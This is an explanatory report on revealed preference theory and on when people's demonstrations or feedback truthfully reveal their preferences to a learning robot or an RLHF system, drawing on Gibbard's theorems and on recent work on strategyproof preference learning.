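# How much of people's reward must come from their own actions for their choices to reveal their preferences

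## What it means for a choice to reveal a preference

Revealed preference is a method of inferring what people want from what they choose. Economists developed it to study shoppers, and computer scientists later adapted it so that robots could learn a person's wishes by watching the person work. The method is simplest when a choice has no consequence except that the person gets what they chose. Often there are other consequences, because someone else responds to the choice. A shop changes its stock after looking at its sales, and an employer sets next year's targets by this year's output. People who know this may choose partly to influence the response.

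Suppose Ida, Tomas and Ruth share a kitchen with a robot. At noon the robot watches each of them cook their own lunch, and in the evening it uses what it saw to choose one dish to cook for all three. Ida likes pie best, likes lasagne well enough and can't stand curry, which Tomas is sure to cook. If she makes lasagne, as Ruth does, the robot will probably make it for dinner too, and Ida will avoid the curry. A robot that sees her cook lasagne can't tell whether she likes it best or is trying to influence dinner. She would enjoy pie more at lunch, but cooking lasagne may get her a better dinner. How much of her reward must come from lunch, rather than dinner, before the robot can assume that she cooks what she likes best?

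*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact answer for a simple model. It proves that if the rewards from people's own actions carry enough weight, the honest choice is best for each person, whatever rule the robot follows. The paper calls a game "collegial" when people obtain a sufficient fraction of the rewards through their own actions.

### What a purchase tells an economist

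The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to be able to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices left the consumer better off. Economists of the time explained demand by utility, originally a quantity of pleasure that nobody had a good way to measure. Samuelson proposed to start again without it, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006).

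If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals that she prefers A to B. We could not infer from her purchase how she ranks the two if she could not have afforded B.

Samuelson's weak axiom adds the condition that a shopper who has revealed a preference for A over B must not reveal a preference for B over A on another day. Suppose rice costs $1 a bag and beans cost $2 a tin, and a shopper spends $10 on two bags and four tins. The next week the prices have swapped, and she spends $10 on four bags and two tins. The second basket would have cost $8 at the first week's prices, so she could have afforded it then but chose the first. The first basket would also have cost $8 at the second week's prices, but that week she chose the second. She has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no fixed ranking in which more food is better than less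 can account for both purchases.

Suppose instead that she buys eight bags of rice and one tin of beans in the first week, again for $10, and that the second week is unchanged. She could have bought the second week's basket for $8 in the first week, so her choice reveals that she prefers the first basket. In the second week the first basket would have cost $17, more than she spent, so buying a different one doesn't contradict that preference. An economist can also answer Samuelson's original question about her, because her choices show that the change in prices left her worse off.

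Preferences can form a cycle even when no single pair reverses, so comparing baskets two at a time can miss an inconsistency. In this example, a shopper spends $2 on one ready meal each day.

| Day | Curry | Lasagne | Pie | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | Curry |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | Lasagne |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | Pie |

On Monday she chooses curry over the cheaper lasagne, on Tuesday lasagne over the cheaper pie, and on Wednesday pie over the cheaper curry. Her choices satisfy the weak axiom, because she never reverses her choice between any two of the dishes when she can afford both. Yet she has ranked curry above lasagne, lasagne above pie, and pie above curry.

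Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap in 1950 with a strong axiom that rules out circles of any length. He and Samuelson both assumed that the economist can observe everything the consumer would buy at every possible price, as Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) point out in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Nobody has data like that. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what an economist can conclude from a finite list of purchases. Hal Varian later named Afriat's condition the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. It forbids any chain of purchases that returns to its starting point if each purchase cost at least as much as the next one in the chain would have cost on the same day, and at least one cost strictly more. Because GARP requires a strict difference somewhere in the chain, it allows a shopper who is indifferent between two baskets at the same price to buy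 one today and the other tomorrow.

Anyone who maximises a fixed utility function and always prefers more to less will make choices that satisfy GARP. Afriat's theorem is the converse. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, increasing and concave utility function explains every purchase on it. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) notes that some condition like "more is better" is necessary, because a person who is indifferent between all baskets could have bought anything.

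The theorem also gives a way to find the utility. Give each purchase t a score uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which one can think of as the worth of a dollar on that day. The list passes if the economist can choose these numbers so that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of basket s on day t − cost of basket t on day t).

In the ready meals example, lasagne was a dollar cheaper than curry on Monday, so lasagne's score must lie below curry's by at least Monday's λ. Likewise, pie's score must lie below lasagne's by at least Tuesday's λ, and curry's below pie's by at least Wednesday's λ. Together, these inequalities require curry's score to lie below itself, which is impossible. If curry had cost $3 on Wednesday instead of $1, its score would no longer have to lie below pie's, and scores of 3 for curry, 2 for lasagne and 1 for pie would satisfy every inequality, with λ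 at 1, 1 and 2 on the three days. The same numbers also give a utility for any basket she never bought, which is the lowest value of the inequality's right-hand side for that basket across the three days.

### The assumption about who is watching

This reasoning uses only baskets and prices. It assumes that the shopper cares about the basket she takes home and not about what anyone will do once they know she took it. That assumption is usually safe in a supermarket with thousands of customers, but it may not be in a small shop. A customer who buys curry so that the owner will keep stocking it has chosen both the curry and its being in stock next month, so an economist who records only "curry" has misidentified what she chose.

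Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, include this point in their definition of the principle, which concerns preferences over objects as the modeller perceives them. In one of their examples, someone receives two candidates' files in a pile and picks A. An observer concludes that the chooser thinks A is the better candidate, but the chooser never looked inside the files and simply likes to take the top one. The observer saw the act correctly but was wrong about what the options were. The robot could misread Ida's choice of lasagne in the same way, but unlike the chooser in the example, she makes her choice because the robot is there to misread it.

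The axioms cannot, in general, detect when a person's choices don't reflect her own preferences. If Ida cooks every day exactly as a lover of lasagne would, her choices fit a stable ranking and pass GARP, even though the ranking isn't hers. Rubinstein and Salant give the extreme example of a person who, through some fault in his "operating system", always does whatever makes him least happy. His choices are also consistent, but an observer who relied on them would infer the reverse of what he wants. Consistency is evidence that someone is maximising something, but a further argument is needed to show that it is what the person wants.

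One way to try to repair the inference is to redescribe the options as packages. Ida then chooses between pie followed by one dinner and lasagne followed by another, and her choice does reveal which package she prefers. But to work out from this whether she prefers the pie itself, the robot would need to know what she expected it to do, and her expectations are no easier to observe than her tastes. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, thought this problem serious enough that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He found it clearest in games, where each person's best move depends on what others will do. Fickinger and colleagues used a different repair, which keeps the original options but makes lunch matter so much that no dinner is worth cooking the wrong lunch for.

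### Robots that learn by watching

Their setting comes from research on how to make robots pursue what people want when nobody can write those wants down correctly. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each option, or each step of a task, a number for how much a particular person values it. The robot doesn't know this function, so it tries to infer it from a *demonstration*, the actions a person takes while being observed. In a common technique, inverse reinforcement learning, the robot looks for a reward function under which the demonstration would have been the best thing to do. This is Samuelson's inference applied to a sequence of actions instead of a shopping basket, and it also leaves out the observer. Fickinger and colleagues observe that methods of this kind commonly assume the robot has no influence on how the person decides.

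An *assistance game* drops that assumption. It treats the person and the robot as two players, each aware that the other will respond. The person on whose behalf the robot acts is its *principal*. With one principal, the game is fully cooperative. The person knows the reward function, the robot doesn't, and both do well when the robot learns it. The person may still act differently than she would alone, but only to teach the robot.

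Interests diverge once there is a second principal with different tastes. In the version with many principals, each of N people has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximise some combination of them all. Fickinger and colleagues mostly use the sum, though another option is the reward of whoever is worst off. Each person, however, wants the robot to maximise only her own reward. To turn N demonstrations into one course of action, the robot needs a rule, which economists call a *mechanism*. Once people know the mechanism, or can guess it, they can look for the demonstration that would turn the outcome in their favour.

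Person i then picks the demonstration τᵢ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

β × Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))]

Rᵢ is her reward function, so the first term is the reward she gets from the demonstration itself, multiplied by a weight β. In the second term, g is the mechanism and τ₋ᵢ is everyone else's demonstrations. E is an expected value, since the mechanism may involve chance. The second term always has a weight of 1, so β measures how much she cares about her own work relative to what the robot does afterwards. This report calls β the *own-work weight*. Her *own-best choice* is the demonstration that maximises the first term alone, which is the one she would give if nobody drew conclusions from it. In this setting, "honest" means giving that demonstration.

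Suppose pie is worth 10 to Ida, lasagne 7 and curry 0, and the robot makes for dinner whichever dish most people cooked for lunch, picking at random if there is a tie. Tomas has made curry and Ruth lasagne. If Ida makes pie, all three dishes tie and dinner is worth 17/3 to her on average, or about 5.7. If she makes lasagne, dinner is lasagne, which is worth 7. With her own lunch weighted by β, pie brings her 10β + 5.7 and lasagne 7β + 7, so pie is better for her only if β is above 4/9. Below that, she does better by making lasagne, which misleads the robot about her favourite dish. At β = 0 only the vote on dinner matters, and a famous impossibility theorem shows that almost any voting rule will sometimes reward a false vote.

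The figure of 4/9 is specific to Ida's tastes, this rule, and a day when Tomas makes curry and Ruth makes lasagne. A robot that doesn't know her tastes can't calculate it. The robot needs a value of β high enough to cover every cook and every lunch the others might make, and there is no reason to expect that value to be nearly as low.

In practice, β depends partly on how often the person acts compared with the robot. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work presented at a workshop in July 2020, starts from the case where a person gives several demonstrations and enjoys the reward of each. The weight on her own work, β, is then the number of demonstrations for each time the robot acts. If Ida cooks ten lunches before the robot cooks one dinner, and every meal counts the same to her, β is 10. If the robot cooks a hundred dinners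 after those ten lunches, β falls to 0.1. A robot that watches a person briefly and then acts for years therefore has poor grounds for assuming that the choices it saw reveal her preferences.

The July version writes the two weights as α and 1 − α, so that they add up to one. This gives the *own-work share*, β/(1 + β), which is often easier to picture:

| Own-work weight β | Own-work share |
|---|---|
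| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

When the own-work share is near 100%, a small increase in it can represent a large increase in the reward a person loses by giving a dishonest demonstration. Going from 91% to 99% makes that loss ten times as large. The share is also calculated from the weights, so it only roughly matches the share of a person's total reward that comes from their own actions. At β = 1, the own-work share is 50%, but Ida makes pie and gets 10 from lunch and 5.7 on average from dinner, so about 64% of her reward comes from her own cooking. The two percentages match only when lunch and dinner are worth the same to her.

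### Three things a choice might reveal

If β is high enough and Ida cooks pie, the robot learns that pie was her top option, meaning that nothing else she could have cooked was better for her. It doesn't learn her full ranking, since she would have made pie whether lasagne or curry was her second choice. It also doesn't learn how strong her preference is, since lasagne might have been nearly as good or much worse.

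Samuelson's shoppers reveal more than their top option because changing prices push them into new comparisons. A robot can learn about a person's lower-ranked options in a similar way. Fickinger and colleagues describe a second scheme in which a person gets the reward for a given choice only the first time she makes it, which gives her a reason to work down her list. But some comparisons never come up as choices. Rubinstein and Salant give the case of two players who each pick a or b. Both players most prefer that they both pick a, then that they both pick b, and least prefer a mismatch. They are like two friends choosing between two cafés without being able to phone. Each friend's choice can show that she would rather go where the other is going, but not that she prefers meeting at the first café to meeting at the second, because neither of them controls where both will be.

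The strength of a preference is even harder to infer from choices, because many sets of scores can satisfy Afriat's inequalities for the same purchases. In the consistent version of the ready-meal week, scores of 3, 2 and 1 for curry, lasagne and pie satisfy them, and so do 12, 10 and 1. The first set puts lasagne halfway between curry and pie, while the second puts it close to curry and far above pie.

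To maximise everyone's total reward, a robot needs to know how strongly each person prefers each option, but a high weight on people's own work only ensures that their choices reveal their favourite. Fickinger and colleagues show in a footnote how much information this can leave out. In a kitchen version of their example, one cook values curry at 0.6, lasagne at 0.4 and pie at 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each honestly cooks their favourite, so one makes curry and the other makes pie. Either dish would give the pair a total of 0.6, while lasagne, which the robot has never seen anyone make, would give them 0.8.

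## Why people misstate preferences when the choice itself costs them nothing

Ida's β would be 0 if she filled in a form about her favourite dish instead of cooking lunch. If Tomas and Ruth put down curry and lasagne, she still gets a better dinner by writing "lasagne" than by writing "pie", and she loses nothing by lying because her answer doesn't affect her lunch.

Her reason for misleading the robot comes from its rule, so a better rule might seem to remove it. Suppose the robot asks everyone to rank the three dishes, gives 2 points to each first choice and 1 to each second choice, and cooks the dish with the most points. This rule is the Borda count. Suppose also that the dishes are worth this much to each person:

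| | Pie | Lasagne | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Tomas | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Ruth | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 24 | 10 |

On a day when Tomas is out, honest rankings from Ida and Ruth give pie and lasagne 3 points each, and the robot tosses a coin. Ida can do better by ranking curry second, which leaves lasagne with 2 points and makes pie the winner. Ruth can lower pie's score the same way. If they both do this, all three dishes get 2 points, and they have a one-in-three chance of getting curry, which neither can stand.

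### What Gibbard proved

Voting theorists call this manipulation, a technical term that the handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses for strategically misreporting one's preferences. A mechanism is *straightforward* if each person, whatever her preferences, has one strategy that is at least as good as any other, whatever the others do. Such a mechanism leaves no room for manipulation, and Ida wouldn't need to guess what Tomas and Ruth were going to put down.

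The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that if chance plays no part, a straightforward mechanism either has at most two possible outcomes or is *dictatorial*, meaning that one fixed person can always get whichever possible outcome she likes best. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a version for voters who submit rankings.

In a majority vote between pie and lasagne, Ida has no reason to vote for the dish she likes less, because her vote could only help that dish win. With a third dish, her best vote may not be for her favourite. It can depend on which two dishes could still win, and that depends on how the others vote. Gibbard proved that every voting rule with at least three possible outcomes has this problem unless it makes one voter a dictator.

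He later allowed for chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) covers rules that turn rankings into a *lottery*, a list of outcomes with a probability for each. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (1978) extends the analysis from rankings to any finite set of actions. Chance allows more mechanisms to be straightforward, but every straightforward mechanism is a random mixture of mechanisms of two simple kinds. In a *unilateral* mechanism, only one person can influence the outcome, by choosing from a fixed menu of lotteries. In a *duple* mechanism, only two outcomes are possible.

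The robot could, for example, draw one of the three names and cook that person's favourite. Ida should then name pie, because her answer counts only if the robot draws her name. Or the robot could draw two of the dishes and hold a majority vote between them. Honesty is best under either rule, but both give a worse dinner on average than lasagne, which would be worth 24 in total. Drawing a name gives an average of 17, and drawing two dishes gives 21.7. Even if lasagne were everyone's favourite, drawing two dishes would leave it out a third of the time. Gibbard's 1977 paper shows that if a strategyproof rule never picks an outcome when everyone prefers some other, it must amount to drawing a name, though the names may have unequal chances.

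Manipulation doesn't always hurt the group. When the robot makes the dish most people name, three honest answers produce a tie worth 17 on average, and Ida's false answer breaks the tie in favor of lasagne, which is worth 24. But the robot has learned something false about her and may rely on it later.

### Demonstrations as votes

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to robots by treating demonstrations as votes. A *trajectory* lists the situation a person is in and the action she takes at each of T steps. With finitely many situations and actions, there are finitely many trajectories. For example, four possible moves at each of ten steps give 4¹⁰ sequences of moves, or about a million. Each of N people gives the robot one trajectory, and the robot's rule turns these N trajectories into a lottery over trajectories that the robot might follow, so trajectories are both the ballots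 and the candidates.

Fickinger and colleagues conclude that a straightforward rule for learning from several people must be a mixture of unilateral and duple mechanisms, so none of the straightforward rules is acceptable. The claim covers "versatile" trajectories, which are best for a range of similar tastes. For mechanisms without chance, the July 2020 version extends the conclusion from β = 0 to any sufficiently small weight β on the demonstration.

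This application is slightly too broad, because Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may have any tastes over the outcomes, while in the robot model a person's reward for a trajectory is the sum of her rewards for its steps. Suppose dinner is a main course and a pudding, with two options for each, and the robot holds a majority vote on each course. If nobody's enjoyment of the pudding depends on the main course, everyone does best to vote honestly on both. The rule can produce four menus and has no dictator. But if Ruth wants cake only after curry, the rule is no longer straightforward, because her best vote on pudding depends on how the others vote on the main course.

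*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this exception for AI systems that make many separate decisions. The impossibility result still holds in full when the robot makes a single choice among three or more options, such as one dish for dinner, or when the reward for a step can depend on everything that came before it.

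### The usual ways out

One established way round Gibbard's theorem is to limit which preferences people can have. Suppose the only question is how many spoonfuls of chilli to put in a shared pot, and each person has a favourite amount and likes the dish less the further the chilli is from that amount. Economists call such preferences *single-peaked*. If Ida wants 4 spoonfuls, Ruth 5 and Tomas 8, the robot can use the median, 5. Ida can't lower the median by asking for 0, because her answer is already below it. She can change it only by asking for more than 5, which would move it further from the 4 she wants.

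Fickinger and colleagues reject this solution because rewards for real tasks often have several peaks. A robot carrying a tray might pass a table on the left or on the right. Someone who is happy with either route doesn't want the one halfway between them, which goes through the table.

Charging people money can also remove the incentive to misstate preferences. Suppose pie is worth $10 to Ida, lasagne is worth $7 to Ruth, and neither would pay anything for the other's dish. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, the robot makes the dish with the higher total value, and each person pays the value the others lose because she takes part. Ida gets pie and pays $7. If lasagne were worth $12 to Ruth, Ida could still get pie by claiming pie was worth $15 to her, but she would then pay $12 for a dinner worth $10 to her.

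Landolt, Maddux and colleagues extended VCG to people who can't put a figure on their costs, in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025). In their main application, households say which of two changes to their electricity use they prefer, and a grid operator estimates their costs from the answers. They prove that the most a household can expect to gain by lying roughly halves each time the number of questions quadruples. The result requires that money can compensate people for their costs and that those costs follow a known form. Fickinger and colleagues assume no payments between the robot and the people it serves. They also point out that willingness to pay is a poor guide to how much people want something when some are richer than others.

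A voting rule that can be manipulated in principle would still be reasonably safe if finding a profitable lie took longer than anyone could wait. Fickinger and colleagues show that this remaining defense does not protect a widely used family of methods for learning from demonstrations.

### How to pull an average

These methods describe each situation by a few numbers called *features*, such as how near a tray is to the edge of the table. A feature's total over a trajectory is its *feature count*. The robot assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of these counts and that people usually choose trajectories with higher rewards. It then pools everyone's demonstrations and looks for the weights that make them most likely.

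In symbols, φ(τ) is the list of feature counts for trajectory τ and ω is the list of weights. The robot assumes that people choose τ with a probability proportional to exp(ω · φ(τ)). The logarithm of the pool's probability is then

ω · (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) − N × log Z(ω),

where Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω · φ(τ)) over all possible trajectories. At the best weights, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

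expected feature counts under ω = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N.

The robot therefore settles on weights whose expected feature counts match the average of the demonstrations. Anyone who knows the other demonstrations can work backwards from this. If person i wants the average to equal her own target f, she should give a demonstration with these counts:

φ(τᵢ) = N × f − (sum of the others' counts).

Suppose that chilli is again the only feature, with a range from 0 to 10 spoonfuls, and that only Ida and Tomas are cooking. Ida's target is 4 and Tomas's is 8. If both cook honestly, the robot uses the average, 6. If Ida knows that Tomas will use 8, she should use 2 × 4 − 8 = 0, which brings the average down to exactly 4. Against her 0, Tomas would like to use 2 × 8 − 0 = 16, but the most he can use is 10, which makes the average 5. Ida would now like to use −2 but has to stay at 0. Neither can do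 better by changing their amount, so the robot sees Ida use 0 and Tomas use 10. Both have exaggerated, and neither demonstration shows how much chilli its cook wants.

The limits from 0 to 10 are a simple case of a general problem. With several features and many steps, the ideal counts may not match anything a person could do. She then needs to find the closest possible demonstration, but she can't check every trajectory. A grid of 30 squares with four moves and 40 steps allows 4⁴⁰ sequences of moves, more than 10²⁴.

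Fickinger and colleagues avoid this search by solving for the probability that the person is in each situation and takes each action at each step. On the same grid, that gives only 30 × 4 × 40 = 4,800 unknowns. The probabilities must match the starting position, and the probability of arriving in a situation must equal the total probability of the actions taken from it at the next step. Both conditions are linear equations. Under these conditions, the method minimises the squared distance between the demonstration's feature counts and the ideal ones. A computer can solve this constrained least-squares problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In a small simulated grid, their solver found a misleading demonstration very quickly.

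The July version makes the weaker claim that the result is an approximate best response, because closeness in feature counts is only a stand-in for the reward a person would get from the robot. The method also requires each person to know the sum of the other people's counts. Ida can watch her housemates cook, but someone in a crowd of strangers would have to guess. A person's influence on the average also shrinks as the crowd grows. With 1,000 cooks and the same range of chilli, one cook can move the average by at most 0.01 of a spoonful.

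### When people compare answers for a chatbot

Even in a crowd, one person can still do a lot of damage if the system lets her claim very strong preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues studied this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. Human labellers mark the better of two answers. A computer infers a reward function from many such marks, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

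In their model, a labeller cares only about how the finished system behaves, so β is exactly 0. A labeller who marks the worse answer never has to use it, whereas Ida has to eat the wrong lunch if she cooks it. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a proof that the standard way of fitting labellers' comparisons amounts to a Borda count when labellers judge answers in different ways.

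Kleine Buening and colleagues' simplest example has two labellers, two answers and two features, which we can think of as clarity and warmth. The first labeller cares only about clarity and the second only about warmth. The system picks the answer with the higher total.

| Answer | Worth to first labeller | Worth to second labeller | True total | What the first labeller pretends | Total the system sees |
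|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blunt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first labeller gets the blunt answer by pretending to dislike warmth, which gains him 0.25 and loses the second labeller 0.5. The pretence works even though the first labeller only marks which of two answers is better. People are expected to waver when two answers are about equally good, so the system treats consistent marks as a sign of a strong preference.

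A larger example shows how much harm one labeller can do. Suppose a system must choose between two answers, and it accepts claims of up to 100 about how strongly a labeller cares about a feature. 100 labellers each care about accuracy with a strength of 1. One more labeller wants something that only the second answer provides, and only in a tiny amount. The second answer also has a lot of ornament, which nobody cares about. He claims to care about ornament with a strength of 100, which equals the combined strength of the other labellers. For some combinations of features, this claim makes the system choose the second answer, giving up almost everything the others wanted for almost no gain to him.

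Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for one published method, assuming unlimited data. Their result describes a worst case, which depends on each honest labeller having much weaker preferences than a dishonest labeller may claim to have.

A method that rules out such lies can also perform very badly. A method is *strategyproof* if a labeller can never do better by lying. They prove that, with N labellers, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/N of the best possible total in the worst case, or at most 1% with 100 labellers.

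The proof treats labelling as voting and applies Gibbard's theorems. Suppose there are N labellers and the system always follows one of them, who slightly prefers answer A to answer B. Everyone else likes B best and gets almost nothing from A. The system gives A, which is worth about 1 in total, when B would have been worth about N. Drawing a labeller at random doesn't help if each has a different favourite and they all have the same close second choice, because no labeller would name that second choice even though it is worth nearly N in total. A vote between two fixed answers is unlikely to include it if there are many possible answers.

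To do better, they assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the system can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Their method estimates each labeller's weight on each feature, takes the median for each feature, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. A labeller whose weight on warmth is already above the median can't raise the median by claiming to care more, just as Ida couldn't lower the median amount of chilli. Under these assumptions, the system provides as much warmth as possible if the median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative, so each feature is decided by a separate vote between two outcomes, like the main course and the pudding. A robot that has to choose one dish doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because making pie means not making curry.

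Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because it relies on a finite number of comparisons from each labeller, and errors in the resulting estimates can let a labeller gain by lying. The possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, as long as they cover the range of what the finished system might do. If the labellers' weights are random draws from a common population, the total approaches the best possible as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow.

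Ordinary RLHF may be less open to manipulation than these examples suggest, but only in ideal conditions. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a system that pools all the labels and then faces the same mix of questions as in training. If labellers always mark the answer they like better, the system's choices affect everyone as if it followed a randomly drawn labeller on each question, so a false mark only pulls the system towards an answer the labeller likes less. If labellers are sometimes inconsistent, this guarantee no longer holds exactly.

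They also find that letting a randomly drawn labeller decide can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. The loss was limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because the disagreements didn't follow that pattern. These calculations treat the recorded choices as sincere, so they measure the loss from using a rule that gives people no reason to lie, not how often people lie.

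A system can also encourage honesty by checking people's reports against later evidence. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), Hao and Duan consider a navigation app that asks drivers whether a road is congested. Drivers may exaggerate to gain more influence over the app's answer. The app compares their reports with road-sensor data that arrive later, and gives accurate drivers more weight the next time. They prove that this makes honest reporting best for drivers without any payments, and that the app's average loss compared with relying on the most accurate driver shrinks towards zero. But the method only works when there is a fact to check, and no later measurement can show the robot whether Ida prefers pie.

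## The proof that a large enough own share makes honest choice best

Ida has to eat what she cooks, so she has a reason to be honest at lunch that she wouldn't have on a form. Fickinger and colleagues use this reason to derive two bounds on β. In both, M is the most that any single step can be worth to anyone.

- Proposition 2 covers rewards that are whole numbers from 0 to M. If β is above M, every mechanism is straightforward.
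- Proposition 3 allows fractions. If β is above M/γ, every mechanism is straightforward, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and any lower reward of theirs.

Fickinger and colleagues posted only one version of the paper, and it contains no proof of either proposition, so the proof below is a reconstruction. The checks and corrections after it are not theirs either.

### One lunch and one dinner

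Suppose each person and the robot take one step each. If Ida's rewards are whole numbers, any dish she likes less than her favourite is worth at least 1 less to her, so cooking it lowers her reward from cooking by at least β. The most she can gain from a different dinner is M, if her favourite would have led to a dinner worth 0 and the other dish leads to one worth M. When β is above M, the loss is larger than any possible gain, so Ida does best to cook her favourite, whatever the robot's rule is and whatever Tomas and Ruth cook.

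The same argument works for fractions. Someone who chooses a lunch other than their favorite now loses at least β × γ, which is more than M if β is above M/γ. Gibbard's theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that people care only about the outcome of a vote and not about the vote they cast.

On a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, β must be above 10, which means an own-work share above 10/11, or about 91%. Ida values pie at 10, lasagne at 7 and curry at 0. Because the gap between her top two is 3, a β above 10/3 would be enough for her, which means a share above about 77%.

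No β below 10/3 is enough to make honesty best for Ida under every rule. Suppose the robot makes curry for dinner if she cooks pie, and pie if she cooks lasagne. Cooking pie, the honest choice, gives her 10β + 0 and cooking lasagne gives her 7β + 10, so honesty is better only if β is above 10/3. Nobody would want such a robot, but the propositions cover every mechanism. At exactly 10/3 the two lunches are equally good. The mechanism is still straightforward, since nothing beats honesty, but if Ida cooks lasagne, the robot can no longer infer that she likes it best.

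γ is the smallest gap in the whole group, so one person who hardly minds between two dishes can raise the threshold for everyone. If pie were worth 9.9 to Ruth and lasagne 10, γ would be 0.1 and the threshold would be 100, although 10/3 would still be enough for Ida and Tomas. The robot also can't calculate γ without knowing the rewards it is trying to learn. Its designer has to assume some smallest gap, and the whole-number condition is one way of doing so.

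Proposition 2 requires rewards of zero or more. Proposition 3 needs this condition too, though Fickinger and colleagues don't repeat it there. If curry made Ida ill and was worth −20 to her, the backwards robot would give her a dinner worth −20 if she chose honestly and 10 if she chose lasagne. She would gain 30 by lying, so β would have to be above 10, while M/γ would still be 10/3. The numerator should be the difference in value between the best and worst responses, which equals M only when the worst is worth 0.

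### What a false choice costs and what it can gain

Both propositions allow for the worst possible rule, so a lower β may be enough for a particular one. Honesty is person i's only best choice, whatever the others do, exactly when every other demonstration τᵢ satisfies

β × (Rᵢ(τᵢ*) − Rᵢ(τᵢ)) > the largest possible value of E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))] − E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ*, τ₋ᵢ))].

Here τᵢ* is her own-best choice, and the maximum is over everything the others might do. β times what she directly loses by departing from it must exceed the most she could gain from the resulting change in the robot's response.

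With the robot that follows the majority at lunch, Ida's threshold was 4/9 when Tomas made curry and Ruth made lasagne. She can change dinner to her advantage only when one of them makes curry and the other makes lasagne, so a threshold of 4/9 is high enough whatever they make for lunch.

It doesn't cover every taste Ida might have. If lasagne were worth 9 to her, she would gain 8/3 by lying and lose only β. Under this rule, nobody with a single favourite and whole-number rewards up to 10 needs a β higher than 8/3. The table compares the thresholds for one lunch and one dinner.

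| What the designer can rely on | β must be above | Own-work share must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Ida's tastes and the majority rule | 4/9 | 31% |
| The majority rule, and whole-number rewards up to 10 | 8/3 | 73% |
| Ida's tastes only | 10/3 | 77% |
| Whole-number rewards up to 10 only | 10 | 91% |

Starting from the top row, giving up either piece of information more than doubles the share needed.

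Economists have also studied partial verification, in which a system can detect a lie only if it is too far from the truth. Those lies carry an infinite penalty, and the rest go unpunished. Fickinger and colleagues describe their own model as a soft version of this. Ida always loses some enjoyment by choosing a false lunch, and she loses more the less she likes it, but a good enough dinner could make up for any lunch.

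In the model, people who choose dishonestly lose out only because they get less of what they like. The reason is less clear in the paper's real-world example. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where posting profanity would have had consequences for them. The pranksters probably would have stopped, but the consequences would have come from employers, who would also be watching. Employees avoid offensive remarks at work whether or not they would mean them, so Tay would have learned what people are willing to say in front of an employer.

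### Making people live with their answers

A designer can also add a penalty for lying where none exists. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, proved a condition of the same form for groups that report their preferences. In one of their examples, a government can afford two of three retraining programmes, and each candidate values one at 1, one at 2 and one at 3. The government picks two programmes, and each candidate then joins whichever of the two they prefer. If the government picks the pair with the highest total reported value, a candidate may falsely rank their second choice last to help their first choice get picked.

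Their scheme usually picks a pair by a lottery that favours pairs with higher totals, in which one candidate's report barely changes the odds. Occasionally it picks a pair at random instead and places each candidate in whichever of the two they claimed to prefer. Honesty is strictly best if

q × p × γ ≥ 2ε.

The left-hand side is the least a candidate can lose on average from the random stage by lying. It is the product of the probability q of the random stage, the probability p that this stage picks a pair on which the lie matters, and the smallest loss γ when it does. The right-hand side is an upper limit on what the candidate can gain by lying in the usual lottery. One report can multiply the probability of any pair by at most e^ε. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, that changes the lottery's value to the candidate by less than 2ε.

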